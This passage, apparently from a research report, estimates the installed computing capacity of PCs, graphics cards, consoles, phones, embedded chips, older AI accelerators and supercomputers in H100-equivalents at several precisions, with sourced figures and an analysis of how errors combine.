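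Sales figures imply fewer than 1.8 billion PCs in use unless the average PC lasts a little over six years. IDC's *2025 Holiday PC Shipments Exceed Expectations as Vendors Accelerate Inventory Purchases* (Ubrani and Bouchard, 2026) reports shipments of 263 million PCs in 2024 and 285 million in 2025, excluding tablets. Shipments were about 350 million in 2021, 290 million in 2022 and 260 million in 2023. This year's total will probably be near 260 million, since IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) reports a 20% fall in the third quarter. With a five-year life, these sales imply 1.4 billion PCs in use.

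That is longer than most companies keep a laptop, but it is plausible once second owners are included. Gamers replace their machines relatively often, yet 24% of the computers in Steam's September survey still ran Windows 10, almost a year after Microsoft ended regular support for it. The low and high estimates below use 1.4 and 2.1 billion PCs.

### Counting graphics cards

A discrete GPU is a separate graphics chip with its own memory, either on a card in a desktop or on a laptop's main board. Most PCs use integrated graphics, which share a chip or package with the CPU and use the computer's ordinary memory. The two kinds need separate estimates because a good gaming card is more than twenty times as fast as typical integrated graphics.

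Jon Peddie Research, a market-research firm, estimates how many graphics cards manufacturers ship each quarter. Peddie (2026), in *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*, reports 12.5 million cards for the second quarter of 2026, which implies about 24 million for the first half of the year. The firm's releases for earlier quarters give these figures:

- In 2024, manufacturers shipped 8.7 million cards in the first quarter and 9.5 million in the second, according to TechPowerUp (2024), and 8.1 million in the third, according to Jon Peddie Research's *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Down in 3Q24* (2024). The total for the year was about 35 million.
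- In 2025, they shipped 9.2 million in the first quarter and 27% more in the second, according to I-Connect007's *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Up 27% QoQ in 2Q25* (2025). Peddie (2025), in *Global add-in board market*, gives 12.0 million for the third quarter. With about 11 million in the fourth, the total was 44 million.

About 120 million cards shipped from 2021 to 2023, 50 million of them in 2021, when cryptocurrency miners and people stuck at home were both buying. Assuming 45 million ship this year, 155 million cards are in use if they last four years, about 220 million if they last five and a half, and 285 million if they last seven.

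Jon Peddie Research also forecasts the installed base, but its forecasts have changed a lot. In 2024 it expected 119 million cards in use by 2028. A year later it expected 152 million by 2029, and it now expects 193 million by 2030. Each number equals four to five years of the sales forecast in the same release, so the increase mostly reflects higher expected sales. The firm's sales forecasts have been unreliable even over a few months. I-Connect007 reported that the firm had predicted a drop of almost 10% in the market for PCs and graphics cards in 2026, but card shipments in the first half were about 14% higher than a year earlier. Peddie suggests that people bought early to avoid price rises.

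Card shipments do not include the GPUs in gaming laptops. In Steam's survey, 17% of discrete GPUs have names that identify them as laptop chips. The true share must be higher because many older laptop chips have the same names as desktop cards. A share of 30% would mean about 90 million laptop GPUs in addition to 220 million cards, for a total of 310 million.

None of these GPUs appear in the counts of frontier accelerators. Epoch AI bases its counts on revenue from Nvidia's data-centre division, which excludes gaming GPUs, so adding the two totals does not count any chip twice.

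### The mix of cards

The best public evidence of how fast people's graphics cards are comes from Valve's monthly survey of computers that use Steam, its online game store. Steam (2026) lists the share of machines with each of about a hundred GPUs in September. Weighting each discrete GPU's rated 16-bit speed by its share gives an average of 44 trillion FLOP/s. For Nvidia's cards, this uses the rated speed when 16-bit products are added up in 32-bit precision.

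| 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Examples | Share of discrete GPUs | Share of their total speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80 | RTX 5090, RTX 4080, RX 9070 XT | 13% | 35% |
| 40–80 | RTX 5070, RTX 4060 Ti, RTX 3080 | 29% | 36% |
| 15–40 | RTX 5060, RTX 3060, most gaming laptops | 42% | 26% |
| Below 15 | GTX 1650, GTX 1060, RX 580 | 16% | 3% |

The fastest 13% of GPUs provide over a third of the capacity, while the slowest 16% provide almost none. The two fastest Nvidia models, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, make up 1.3% of the GPUs and 5% of the capacity. The total therefore depends heavily on the number of new, expensive cards and very little on the number of old ones.

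Steam users are more likely than other computer owners to have a discrete GPU. About 80% of the machines in the September survey had an identifiable one. Applying that share to 1.8 billion PCs would give 1.4 billion discrete GPUs, more than four times the estimate from sales. The survey is useful for estimating the mix of GPUs, but not how many people own one.

Even the mix has several problems:

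- The survey covers only Steam users who agree to take part, as TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) notes. It misses office workstations, old cards in family computers, and machines that people use only for AI work.
- The September sample had an unusual number of Chinese users. The share of machines set to Simplified Chinese rose by 7.4 percentage points in one month, and the RTX 5070's share rose by 2.3 points to 5.9%. By November, the card was back to 3.7%. Reversing the September changes lowers the average speed by only about 4%, so this problem affects individual cards more than the total.
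- Some machines with both kinds of graphics reported the wrong one. According to TweakTown's *Valve updates Steam to fix incorrect GPU data*, the survey undercounted discrete GPUs, and Valve's fix is to record whichever graphics processor has the most memory. Laptops often have both kinds, so the error probably made gaming laptops look rarer than they are.

Raising the laptop share from 17% to 30% lowers the average to about 41 trillion FLOP/s. Owners who do not use Steam probably have slower cards, and reducing the average by another quarter to account for this gives a central estimate of 30 trillion. That reduction is a judgement, since no comparable survey covers these owners. The low estimate is 20 trillion. The high estimate, 40 trillion, assumes that Steam users' cards are almost typical.

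Memory limits the use of these cards for training, but Steam's memory figures are unreliable. The September survey listed 24 gigabytes of graphics memory on 5.5% of machines, but the named cards with that amount, such as the RTX 4090 and RTX 3090, accounted for only 1.4%. In November, the share of machines with 16 gigabytes fell by 9 points without a matching change in the list of cards, and TechPowerUp suspects a reporting error. Counting by card name is safer and suggests that about 2% of discrete GPUs have at least 24 gigabytes, which would be 5 to 7 million cards worldwide.

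### Cards that once mined cryptocurrency

Miners bought millions of graphics cards before Ethereum stopped mining in September 2022. At its peak that year, the Ethereum network made about 10¹⁵ guesses a second. A typical card made around 50 million, so about 20 million cards could have done all the work. The real number of cards was probably somewhat lower because specialised machines did part of it.

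Most of these mining cards were ordinary gaming cards, so the shipment figures already include them. The exceptions are cards without display outputs that Nvidia sold specifically for miners, which were a small part of the total. Many former mining cards were resold to gamers. If half of the 20 million still work and average 25 trillion FLOP/s, they have about 250,000 H100e, or less than 3% of the estimate for discrete GPUs. Cards in idle mining rigs may matter more than their share of computing power, because a single owner already has them in one building with enough power and cooling.

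### Integrated graphics, CPUs and AI units in PCs

About 1.5 billion PCs have only integrated graphics. Their speeds range from under 1 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits in an office laptop from 2018 to 8 trillion or more in a recent one. An average of 3 trillion gives a total of 4.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, about half the total for all discrete GPUs.

The totals leave out CPUs because they would add little. A typical PC's CPU has about six cores that run at 3 billion cycles a second. Steam found that 96% of its users' machines had 256-bit vector units, while only 27% had 512-bit units. At 32 operations per cycle in each core, a typical CPU does about 0.6 trillion FLOP/s. The CPUs in all 1.8 billion PCs would together reach about 10²¹ FLOP/s, or 8% of what the PCs' graphics processors can do at 16 bits.

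NPUs are newer but spreading quickly. Gartner (2025) estimates that PCs with NPUs made up 15% of shipments in 2024 and 31% in 2025. Applying those shares to IDC's totals gives about 128 million machines. If half of this year's PCs have NPUs, the installed base is about 260 million. At an average of 25 trillion 8-bit operations a second each, these NPUs total about 3.3 million H100e at 8 bits, but they add nothing to the 16-bit estimate.

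| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete GPUs in use | 200 million | 310 million | 420 million |
| Average 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| H100e in discrete GPUs | 4.0 million | 9.4 million | 17.0 million |
| PCs with only integrated graphics | 1.2 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Average 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| H100e in integrated graphics | 2.4 million | 4.6 million | 6.9 million |
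| **H100e in all PCs** | **6.5 million** | **14 million** | **24 million** |

AI Impacts estimated that all graphics processors together had 3.95 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at 32 bits in early 2023. The central estimate for PC graphics now is about 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at the same precision. If both figures are right and cover similar hardware, capacity has grown by about 15% a year, which is reasonable for a market with flat unit sales and faster models each year. The comparison is loose because the market data AI Impacts used may also have included phone graphics processors.

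### Game consoles

Consoles are the easiest group to estimate because three companies make nearly all of them, their sales are well documented, and almost every unit of a model has the same chip. The main uncertainty is how many older consoles people still use. The sales figures below are approximate, and those for models still in production include estimated sales for 2026.

| Console | Sold (millions) | In use (millions) | 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP/s) |
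|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 5 | 105 | 95 | 21 | 2.0 × 10²¹ |
| Xbox Series X and S | 33 | 30 | 15 | 4.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Switch 2 | 30 | 30 | 6 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |
| PlayStation 4 | 117 | 45 | 3 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Switch | 155 | 100 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Xbox One | 58 | 20 | 2 | 0.4 × 10²⁰ |
| All | 498 | 320 | | 2.9 × 10²¹ |

The total is 2.9 million H100e, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 3.7 million. The PlayStation 5 provides about 70% of it, so doubling the number of older consoles in use would raise the total by less than a tenth. The Xbox speed is an average of the Series X and the Series S, and the Series X is three times as fast as the Series S.

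In 2010 the US Air Force linked about 1,700 PlayStation 3s into a research supercomputer. The project depended on a feature that let owners install another operating system, and Sony withdrew that feature the same year. Current consoles normally run only software that the manufacturer has approved, so a government that wanted to use them for other computing would need the manufacturers' cooperation or a way around their security.

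A much-repeated claim about the game Fortnite gives a rough check on the scale of gaming hardware. Zuhair reports in *Fortnite Gamers’ PCs Have More Combined Compute Than the Top 500 Supercomputers* that the head of the company behind the game put its players' PCs and consoles at up to 30 gigawatts. Fortnite has 110 to 120 million players a month, so that is about 260 watts per player, in line with a recent console or mid-range gaming PC. The figure is the total power the machines could draw, not what they draw at any one time, and Zuhair notes that it isn't comparable to the power of an AI data centre. It supports the view that there are hundreds of millions of capable gaming machines, but it doesn't measure their speed.

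### Phones and tablets

Manufacturers ship about 1.2 billion smartphones a year. Phones last four years on average, including their time with second owners, so about 4.8 billion are in use. Another 700 million or so tablets use similar chips, and IDC's PC figures exclude them.

Expensive and cheap phones differ more in speed than most gaming cards do. A recent flagship's graphics processor does about 4 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, while a $100 phone may do 0.2 trillion or less. Multiplying the number of phones by a flagship's speed would therefore overstate the total about threefold. The next table gives representative speeds, in trillions of operations a second, for phones of all ages still in use. The split between classes is a judgement based on typical prices.

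| Class | In use (billions) | CPU, 16-bit | Graphics, 16-bit | NPU, 8-bit | Graphics total (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship phones | 1.2 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 20 | 4.2 × 10²¹ |
| Mid-range phones | 1.7 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 1.7 × 10²¹ |
| Cheap phones | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | None | 0.4 × 10²¹ |
| Tablets | 0.7 | 0.4 | 2 | 6 | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
| All | 5.5 | | | | 7.7 × 10²¹ |

The graphics total equals 7.8 million H100e. It would be 4.3 million with 4.7 billion devices averaging 0.9 trillion FLOP/s, and 12.7 million with 6.3 billion devices averaging 2 trillion. Flagships are a quarter of all phones but account for two-thirds of total phone graphics speed and more than three-quarters of total phone NPU speed.

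### Why phone TOPS overstate training capacity

The NPUs in the same devices can together perform about 3.5 × 10²² operations a second, or 18 million H100e at 8 bits. That is more than twice the H100e total for graphics processors, but most of it would not help train a model because it is 8-bit integer computation.

Phone makers also do not always rate successive chips the same way. Apple's rating for the NPU in its best phones rose from 17 trillion operations a second in 2022 to 35 trillion in 2023. Much of that increase probably came from quoting 8-bit instead of 16-bit speed, rather than from faster hardware.

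Memory is a harder limit. A phone with 8 gigabytes might have 4 free while the operating system and other software are running. At 16 bytes per parameter, it could train a model with about 250 million parameters. A cheap phone with 1 gigabyte free could train one with about 60 million. Even a small modern language model has billions of parameters, so training one would require splitting each copy across many phones.

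Batteries limit how long a phone can work. A large one stores about 19 watt-hours, so it would run down in under four hours even if heat limited the phone to about 5 watts. A phone in continuous use would have to stay plugged in, which wears out the battery faster. DeLong adds that security systems prevent outsiders from using many devices that are not in data centres.

### Cars, televisions and other embedded chips

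Many other products contain processors, but nobody has a good count of how fast they are. A rough estimate at 16 bits has three parts:

- **Cars.** Perhaps 30 million cars have powerful driver-assistance computers, with an average rating of about 100 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That comes to 3 × 10²¹ operations a second, or 1.5 million H100e at 8 bits. Most of it is in integer units for running finished models, so the 16-bit figure may be only a tenth as high, at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.
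- **Televisions and set-top boxes.** About 1.5 billion devices with small graphics processors, at 0.1 trillion FLOP/s each, would add 1.5 × 10²⁰.
- **Everything else.** Manufacturers ship nearly 30 billion chips a year with Arm processor cores, and most are microcontrollers in products such as appliances, sensors and toys. Five years of shipments at 1 billion operations a second per chip would give another 1.5 × 10²⁰.

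The sum is 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or about 0.6 million H100e, but anything from 0.1 to 3 million is plausible. The range is so wide because the speed of each chip is uncertain. For the last item, assuming 100 million operations a second per chip instead of 1 billion would cut the contribution to 1.5 × 10¹⁹, while assuming 10 billion would raise it to 1.5 × 10²¹, more than the central estimate for all embedded chips. An error here would matter little in practice, because a microcontroller often has less than a megabyte of memory and could not store any useful part of a large model.

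### How precision changes the comparison

The next table gives the central estimates in millions of H100e at three precisions. The 8-bit column uses integer speed and counts the NPU where it is the fastest unit.

| Group | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete GPUs in PCs | 65 | 9.4 | 17 |
| PCs with only integrated graphics | 34 | 4.6 | 7 |
| All PCs | 98 | 14 | 24 |
| Phones and tablets | 57 | 7.8 | 18 |
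| Consoles | 22 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

PCs have the most total computing power at every precision, followed by phones and then consoles. PCs have 1.7 times as much as phones at 32 bits but only 1.3 times as much at 8 bits, because so many phones have NPUs. Phones and tablets also move slightly ahead of discrete GPUs at 8 bits, though the difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. Giving all flagship phones in use the ratings of this year's models would put phones ahead of all PCs.

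The 8-bit figure for consoles is less certain than the other two console figures because so much of it comes from one model. Sony rates the PlayStation 5 Pro at 300 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so 6 million of them would account for about a third of the 8-bit total. That total uses the 16-bit speed for the standard PlayStation 5.

Together, the three groups can do about 9 × 10²² operations a second at 8 bits, nine times DeLong's guess for all the world's computers combined. Hilbert and López found that in 2007 phones and handheld organisers had 6% of general-purpose capacity and consoles had 25%. Phones and tablets now have about a third of the three groups' capacity at 16 bits, and consoles have 12%.

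The 16-bit column is the most relevant for training. Discrete GPUs provide 1.2 times as much computing power as phones and tablets at peak speed, but more than twice as much at sustained speed, because their utilisation is 37%, compared with 20% for phones and tablets.

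## Older AI accelerators and scientific supercomputers

Accelerators sold before Epoch AI's counts begin probably still provide about 0.5 million H100e at 16 bits, with a plausible range of 0.15 to 1.1 million. Scientific supercomputers add only about 0.1 million, because most of their chips are already counted in other classes. CPU-only servers provide far more, at 4.9 million H100e, but much of the older accelerator and supercomputer hardware has matrix units and is already in large buildings with fast links between machines.

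### Accelerators sold before the counts begin

Epoch AI started its counts in 2022 or later mainly because there is less information about earlier years, so estimates for those years are rough. Nvidia sold four generations of data-centre chips between 2016 and 2021: Pascal, Volta, Turing and Ampere. The Pascal P100 does about 21 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The Volta V100, Nvidia's first chip with matrix units, does 125 trillion, and the Ampere A100 does 312 trillion, or 0.32 H100e.

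One way to estimate Nvidia's installed computing power at the end of 2021 is to work backwards from later totals. In February 2025, Epoch AI found that this computing power had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, and that the Hopper generation (the H100 and its relatives) provided 77% of it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) cites public estimates that Nvidia had made 2.5 to 4.5 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2024. If those chips provided 77% of the total, the total was 3.2 to 5.8 million H100e. At 2.3-fold annual growth, it would have been 0.27 to 0.48 million H100e three years earlier.

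An estimate based on revenue gives a similar total. Nvidia's data-centre business took in about $26 billion over the six financial years to January 2022. At typical prices, $17 billion of that would have bought 400,000 Pascal chips, 700,000 V100s, 900,000 of the smaller Turing T4s and 750,000 A100s. Together, those chips equal 0.39 million H100e. The rest of the revenue came from networking equipment, complete systems and other chips. This check is not fully independent, because estimates of Nvidia's output generally start from its revenue.

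Google kept its early TPUs for its own data centres, so there are no sales figures to work from. Pilz and colleagues cite more than 4 million TPUs by early 2025. If 800,000 of them date from before 2023 and average 200 trillion operations a second, they add 0.16 million H100e. AI Impacts' best guess for early 2023 was a fifth of that.

The next table is in thousands of H100e at 16 bits. The last row, which covers makers such as AMD, Huawei and Amazon before 2024, is little more than a guess. The last three columns use the normal survival curve from AI Impacts, each with a different mean lifetime.

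| Accelerators | As sold | Average age (years) | Left with a 5-year life | 6-year life | 8-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Pascal | 6 | 9.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nvidia Volta and Turing | 148 | 7.5 | 7 | 23 | 93 |
| Nvidia Ampere, to the end of 2021 | 237 | 5.5 | 87 | 149 | 225 |
| Google TPUs, to the end of 2022 | 162 | 5 | 81 | 121 | 158 |
| Others, to the end of 2023 | 200 | 4 | 150 | 182 | 199 |
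| All | 753 | | 325 | 475 | 676 |

GPUs could last eight years on average, since most of Titan's had no recorded failure, but owners often retire chips that still work. Oak Ridge switched off Titan's successor, Summit, in late 2024 after a little over six years. Summit was the leading AI supercomputer in January 2019, according to Pilz and colleagues, but its 27,648 V100s have only about as much computing power as 3,500 H100s.

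The wider range of 0.15 to 1.1 million H100e also allows for errors in the sales figures. Epoch AI's 8-bit rule would lower the central estimate by roughly a quarter, because V100s and early TPUs gain no speed at 8 bits. Either way, the older chips are a few per cent of the AI hardware now installed. Epoch AI puts that total at more than 15 million H100e, according to 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*.

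### Defining "older" by chip generation

A treaty might instead define older chips by their design, for example as everything before Hopper. That would make inspection easier, since an A100 looks the same whenever it was sold, but it would reclassify many chips.

Pilz and colleagues cite estimates of 1.5 to 3 million A100s made by 2025. Subtracting the 750,000 sold before 2022 from the middle of that range leaves 1.5 million, or 0.47 million H100e. About 0.43 million H100e would still be in use if the chips last six years. Under the generation-based definition, the older Nvidia stock would therefore be about 0.6 million H100e instead of 0.17 million.

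Adding this larger figure to Epoch AI's total would count the later A100s twice. Correcting this would mean subtracting the full 0.47 million from Epoch AI's total, which still includes retired chips, even though only 0.43 million goes into the older class. The estimates here avoid the problem by keeping the sales dates as the dividing line.

### What the TOP500 measures

The TOP500 ranks supercomputers by LINPACK, a program that solves a large set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. The standard method, which eliminates one unknown after another, takes about ⅔*n*³ operations for *n* equations. Dividing that number by the running time gives the machine's measured speed. Solving 20 million equations takes about 5.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would take El Capitan, the fastest American machine, about 49 minutes.

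Most of the work in the LINPACK test is matrix multiplication, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. A companion test called HPCG depends much more on memory and communication. The Chinese machine LineShine leads both rankings, but its HPCG speed is only 1% of its LINPACK speed.

The machines on the November 2026 TOP500 list have a combined measured speed of 1.957 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, up 4.4% since June, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). The ten fastest machines are the same as in June. The next table gives their speeds from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), in units of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at 64 bits. The H100e figures use 16-bit specifications and chip counts calculated from the listed core counts. For example, JUPITER Booster has 4,801,344 cores and each of its Nvidia chips has 204 cores, so it holds 23,536 chips.

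| Machine | Measured | Theoretical | H100e at 16 bits | Class that includes its main chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.20 | 2.74 | 11,000 | Supercomputers |
| El Capitan | 1.81 | 2.82 | 45,000 | Frontier accelerators |
| Frontier | 1.35 | 2.06 | 15,000 | Older accelerators |
| Aurora | 1.01 | 1.98 | 54,000 | Supercomputers |
| JUPITER Booster | 1.00 | 1.23 | 24,000 | Frontier accelerators |
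| HPC7 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 14,000 | Frontier accelerators |
| Eagle | 0.56 | 0.85 | 14,000 | Frontier accelerators |
| HPC6 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 5,000 | Frontier accelerators |
| Fugaku | 0.44 | 0.54 | 2,000 | Supercomputers |
| Alps | 0.43 | 0.57 | 10,000 | Frontier accelerators |
| Top ten | 9.86 | 14.25 | 194,000 | |

The top ten machines account for half of the list's total measured speed, and they reach 69% of their theoretical speed. If the other 490 reach 60% to 75% of theirs, the list's total theoretical speed is 2.7 to 3.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

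Machines with GPUs or similar accelerators probably provide 65–80% of the measured speed. ServerNews reports that 291 of the 500 machines have accelerators, including eight of the top ten. The 65% estimate assumes that accelerated machines outside the top ten are no faster than the others, and the 80% estimate assumes that they provide 85% of the speed outside the top ten. The share cannot exceed 87%, because LineShine and Fugaku, which use only CPUs, provide 13%.

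### From 64 bits to H100e

HPL-MxP, a mixed-precision version of LINPACK, is closer to AI work. It does the elimination with shorter numbers, often 16-bit, then repeatedly calculates and corrects the error in the rough answer until it is as accurate as a 64-bit result. The score is still based on ⅔*n*³ operations, so a machine that finishes sooner scores higher.

The gain depends on the hardware. El Capitan is 9.6 times faster on this test than on ordinary LINPACK, and a SoftBank machine with Nvidia B200 chips is 24.4 times faster. LineShine is only 3.6 times faster, which TOP500 (2026) considers consistent with its CPU-only design. Pilz and colleagues report a similar contrast between Eagle and Fugaku. Eagle is only slightly faster on LINPACK but almost seven times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic.

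The choice of conversion can therefore change the value of the whole list about twentyfold:

| Conversion | H100e for the whole list |
|---|---|
| Measured 64-bit speed ÷ H100's 16-bit peak | 20,000 |
| Measured speed × 7.8, the average gain on HPL-MxP, ÷ H100's 16-bit peak | 150,000 |
| Theoretical 64-bit speed ÷ H100's 64-bit peak | 420,000 |
| Theoretical 16-bit speed ÷ H100's 16-bit peak | 370,000 |

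Only the last two compare peak speeds at the same precision. They nearly agree because most of the list's speed comes from accelerators that, like the H100, are roughly 7 to 27 times as fast at 16 bits as at 64. But they can differ widely for individual machines. LineShine, for example, is worth about 41,000 H100e at 64 bits but only 11,000 at 16.

The 16-bit total is based on the assumptions that accelerated machines account for 70% of the theoretical speed outside the top ten, and that their 16-bit speed averages 17 times their 64-bit speed, compared with three times for CPU-only machines. These assumptions give an average multiplier of about 13 across the whole list. A multiplier anywhere from 8 to 20 is plausible, which puts the total between 0.2 and 0.6 million H100e.

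### Removing what other classes already include

Most of those 0.37 million H100e are already counted in other classes. Six of the top ten machines use frontier accelerators, which total 112,000 H100e. Further down the list, Nvidia's Hopper and Ampere chips are the most common accelerators. TOP500 counted them in 169 of the 277 accelerated machines in June. The frontier and older classes include all of these chips. The AMD chips in the Frontier supercomputer are in the last row of the table of older accelerators.

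The estimate for CPU-only servers also includes supercomputers built from standard Intel or AMD servers, because market analysts count those servers when manufacturers ship them.

The three remaining supercomputers use hardware from outside the usual markets. LineShine and Fugaku have specially designed CPUs, and Aurora has 63,744 Intel GPUs, a line that Epoch AI does not track. Together they provide 67,000 H100e. Aurora's listed theoretical speed implies that its GPUs run well below the clock speed on their specification sheet. Allowing for this would reduce the total to about 45,000 H100e.

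### What public lists leave out

Owners decide whether to submit a machine to the TOP500. The Next Platform (2025) reports that China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois do not take part, even if they run LINPACK when testing new systems. Chinese owners stopped submitting in 2022, according to Pilz and colleagues, presumably to reduce scrutiny and avoid American sanctions.

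One missing machine can make a large difference to the TOP500 list. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) describes LineShine as previously unlisted, and its speed equalled almost 60% of the list's growth in the half-year to June. TOP500 (2026) reports no other big Chinese system in November, but at least two exist, OceanLight and Tianhe-3A. Morgan (2026), in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, gives their theoretical speeds as 1.5 × 10¹⁸ and 2.05 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s respectively, and suspects that China has several more machines of this size.

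OceanLight and Tianhe-3A add about 14,000 H100e if their processors are four times as fast at 16 bits as at 64. With an allowance for a few others, the central estimate for supercomputers is about 0.1 million H100e. Even if the unlisted machines had ten times the capacity of those two, the total would be about 0.2 million.

One of November's new entries is a China Telecom system that, according to ServerNews, uses accelerators from MetaX, a Chinese company that is not among the five chip designers in Epoch AI's counts. The frontier total therefore also omits recent chips from such companies, which are too new to count as older accelerators.

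The largest systems missing from the TOP500 are commercial. One is Colossus, owned by the AI company xAI, which in March 2025 had 200,000 AI chips and a 16-bit speed of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, more than half the estimate for the whole list. Pilz and colleagues explain that running LINPACK takes machines and engineers away from paid work, and that companies prefer to keep competitors uncertain about their computing power. The list does include some cloud and telecom systems, which Morgan says distort it because they do no real scientific computing.

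A determined search finds only a little more. Pilz and colleagues combined company announcements, TOP500 entries and more than 20,000 websites into a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers, then compared it with estimates of how many chips manufacturers had made. They concluded that they had found 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity:

| Chips | Share found in the dataset |
|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 20–37% |
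| AMD MI300 | 18% |
| A100 | 8–16% |
| Google TPUs | Under 4% |
| H20, made for China | 0% |

Coverage also varied by owner, from 43% of Meta's capacity to none of Apple's. Multiplying the supercomputer estimate by five or ten to correct for incomplete coverage would be a mistake, because governments disclose more about their machines than companies do, and most of the missing capacity is commercial AI chips, which Epoch AI already counts from sales. Incomplete lists matter mainly for machines like LineShine, whose processors aren't sold in a market that analysts track.

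## Adding up the total and checking it

The world's non-frontier hardware has a combined peak speed of about 3 × 10²² FLOP/s at 16 bits, or 31 million H100e. This figure, which no published source gives, is the sum of the estimates for each class of hardware in the last three sections. Those estimates combine cited sales and survey data with judgements about lifetimes and speeds.

The table gives each central estimate in millions of H100e, with the low and high estimates in brackets.

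| Class | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | 98 (46–168) | 14 (6.5–24) | 24 (11–41) |
| Phones and tablets | 57 (31–93) | 7.8 (4.3–12.7) | 18 (10–29) |
| CPU-only servers | 12 (6–19) | 4.9 (1.8–9.6) | 5.1 (1.9–10) |
| Game consoles | 22 (15–28) | 2.9 (2.0–3.7) | 2.8 (1.9–3.6) |
| Cars, televisions and other embedded chips | 5.6 (0.9–28) | 0.6 (0.1–3) | 1.7 (0.3–8.5) |
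| Older accelerators | 0.5 (0.2–1.1) | 0.5 (0.15–1.1) | 0.4 (0.1–0.8) |
| Supercomputers | 0.2 (0.1–0.4) | 0.1 (0.05–0.2) | 0.1 (0.05–0.2) |
| **Total** | **195 (99–338)** | **31 (15–54)** | **52 (25–93)** |
| Total in operations a second | 1.3 × 10²² | 3.0 × 10²² | 1.0 × 10²³ |

For most classes, the 32-bit and 8-bit ranges are the 16-bit range scaled to the central value at each precision. Servers need a separate calculation because their matrix and vector units speed up by different amounts at lower precision. Including the host CPUs in AI servers would add about 1 million H100e at 16 bits.

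PCs have the largest share of the total at every precision, with 50% at 32 bits, 45% at 16 and 46% at 8. Phones and tablets come second, and their share is largest at 8 bits (35%) because of their NPUs. Servers' share is largest at 16 bits (16%), compared with 6% at 32 bits. Older accelerators and supercomputers together make up less than 2% at every precision, so even a large error in those two classes would hardly change the total.

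### How the errors combine

Suppose that three factors in a product could each be off by a factor of 2. If all three are too high, the product is 8 times too high. But if the errors are independent, some will probably be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. The usual rule for independent errors works with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

**combined factor = exp(√((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + (ln f₃)²))**

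Three independent errors, each a factor of 2, combine to a factor of 2 to the power √3, or about 3.3. If two of the errors have the same cause and always move together, they act as a single factor of 4, and the combined factor rises to about 4.7.

The range for discrete GPUs, for example, is 4 to 17 million H100e, which assumes that the estimates of their number and average speed are either both too high or both too low. If the two errors were independent, the range would be about 5 to 14 million.

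If the errors in the classes are independent, the distance from the central total to either end of its range is the square root of the sum of the squared distances for each class. For the 16-bit column, this gives 22 to 43 million H100e. The table's wider range of 15 to 54 million applies only if every class's estimate is off in the same direction.

Some of the errors do move together:

- **Market-research scope.** IDC's shipment data affect the estimates for PCs and servers, so a change in how IDC counts could shift both. Definitions also differ between firms. For 2025, Gartner (2026) puts spending on "data center systems" at $506 billion, while IDC's figure for servers alone is $444.1 billion, according to ITPro's *Memory shortages take the shine off record-breaking server growth*.
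- **Lifetimes.** High prices give owners of PCs, phones and servers the same reason to keep old machines. A longer life raises the estimates for phones and servers. It has less effect on the number of PCs, which Microsoft's count of active devices partly fixes, and it would make the average PC older and slower.
- **Peak ratings.** All the classes use specification-sheet speeds. Part of this error cancels because the H100's rating is a peak too. The assumption that training keeps its running sums at 32 bits does not cancel, because it halves the speed of Nvidia's gaming cards but not that of an H100.

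Simulations can miss these links. In its analysis of chip supply, Epoch AI draws each uncertain input at random many times, independently of the others, and reports the middle 90% of the results. Here, that method would give too narrow a range unless it drew the linked inputs together. A range of 20 to 45 million H100e at 16 bits reasonably allows for partly linked errors, though it is a judgement and not a calculated confidence interval.

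### Spending on hardware

AI Impacts estimated the world total in 2016 by multiplying hardware spending by the speed a dollar could buy. The same method now works best for PCs, phones and tablets. Gartner puts spending on devices at $790 billion in 2025 and forecasts $868 billion for 2026. The next table divides the 2025 spending into three groups and uses representative prices and speeds for new devices.

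| Purchase | Share of spending | Price | 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | FLOP/s per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 60% | $400 | 1.8 | 4.5 × 10⁹ |
| Gaming PCs | 10% | $1,500 | 45 | 3.0 × 10¹⁰ |
| Other PCs and tablets | 30% | $800 | 5 | 6.3 × 10⁹ |

The average is 7.6 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per dollar, so the devices bought in 2025 add up to about 6 million H100e. If devices last five years, and the total computing speed of each year's purchases grew 15% a year up to 2025 and stayed level in 2026, the stock is 4.3 times the 2025 purchases, or 26 million H100e. The class estimates for PCs, phones and tablets add up to 22 million H100e.

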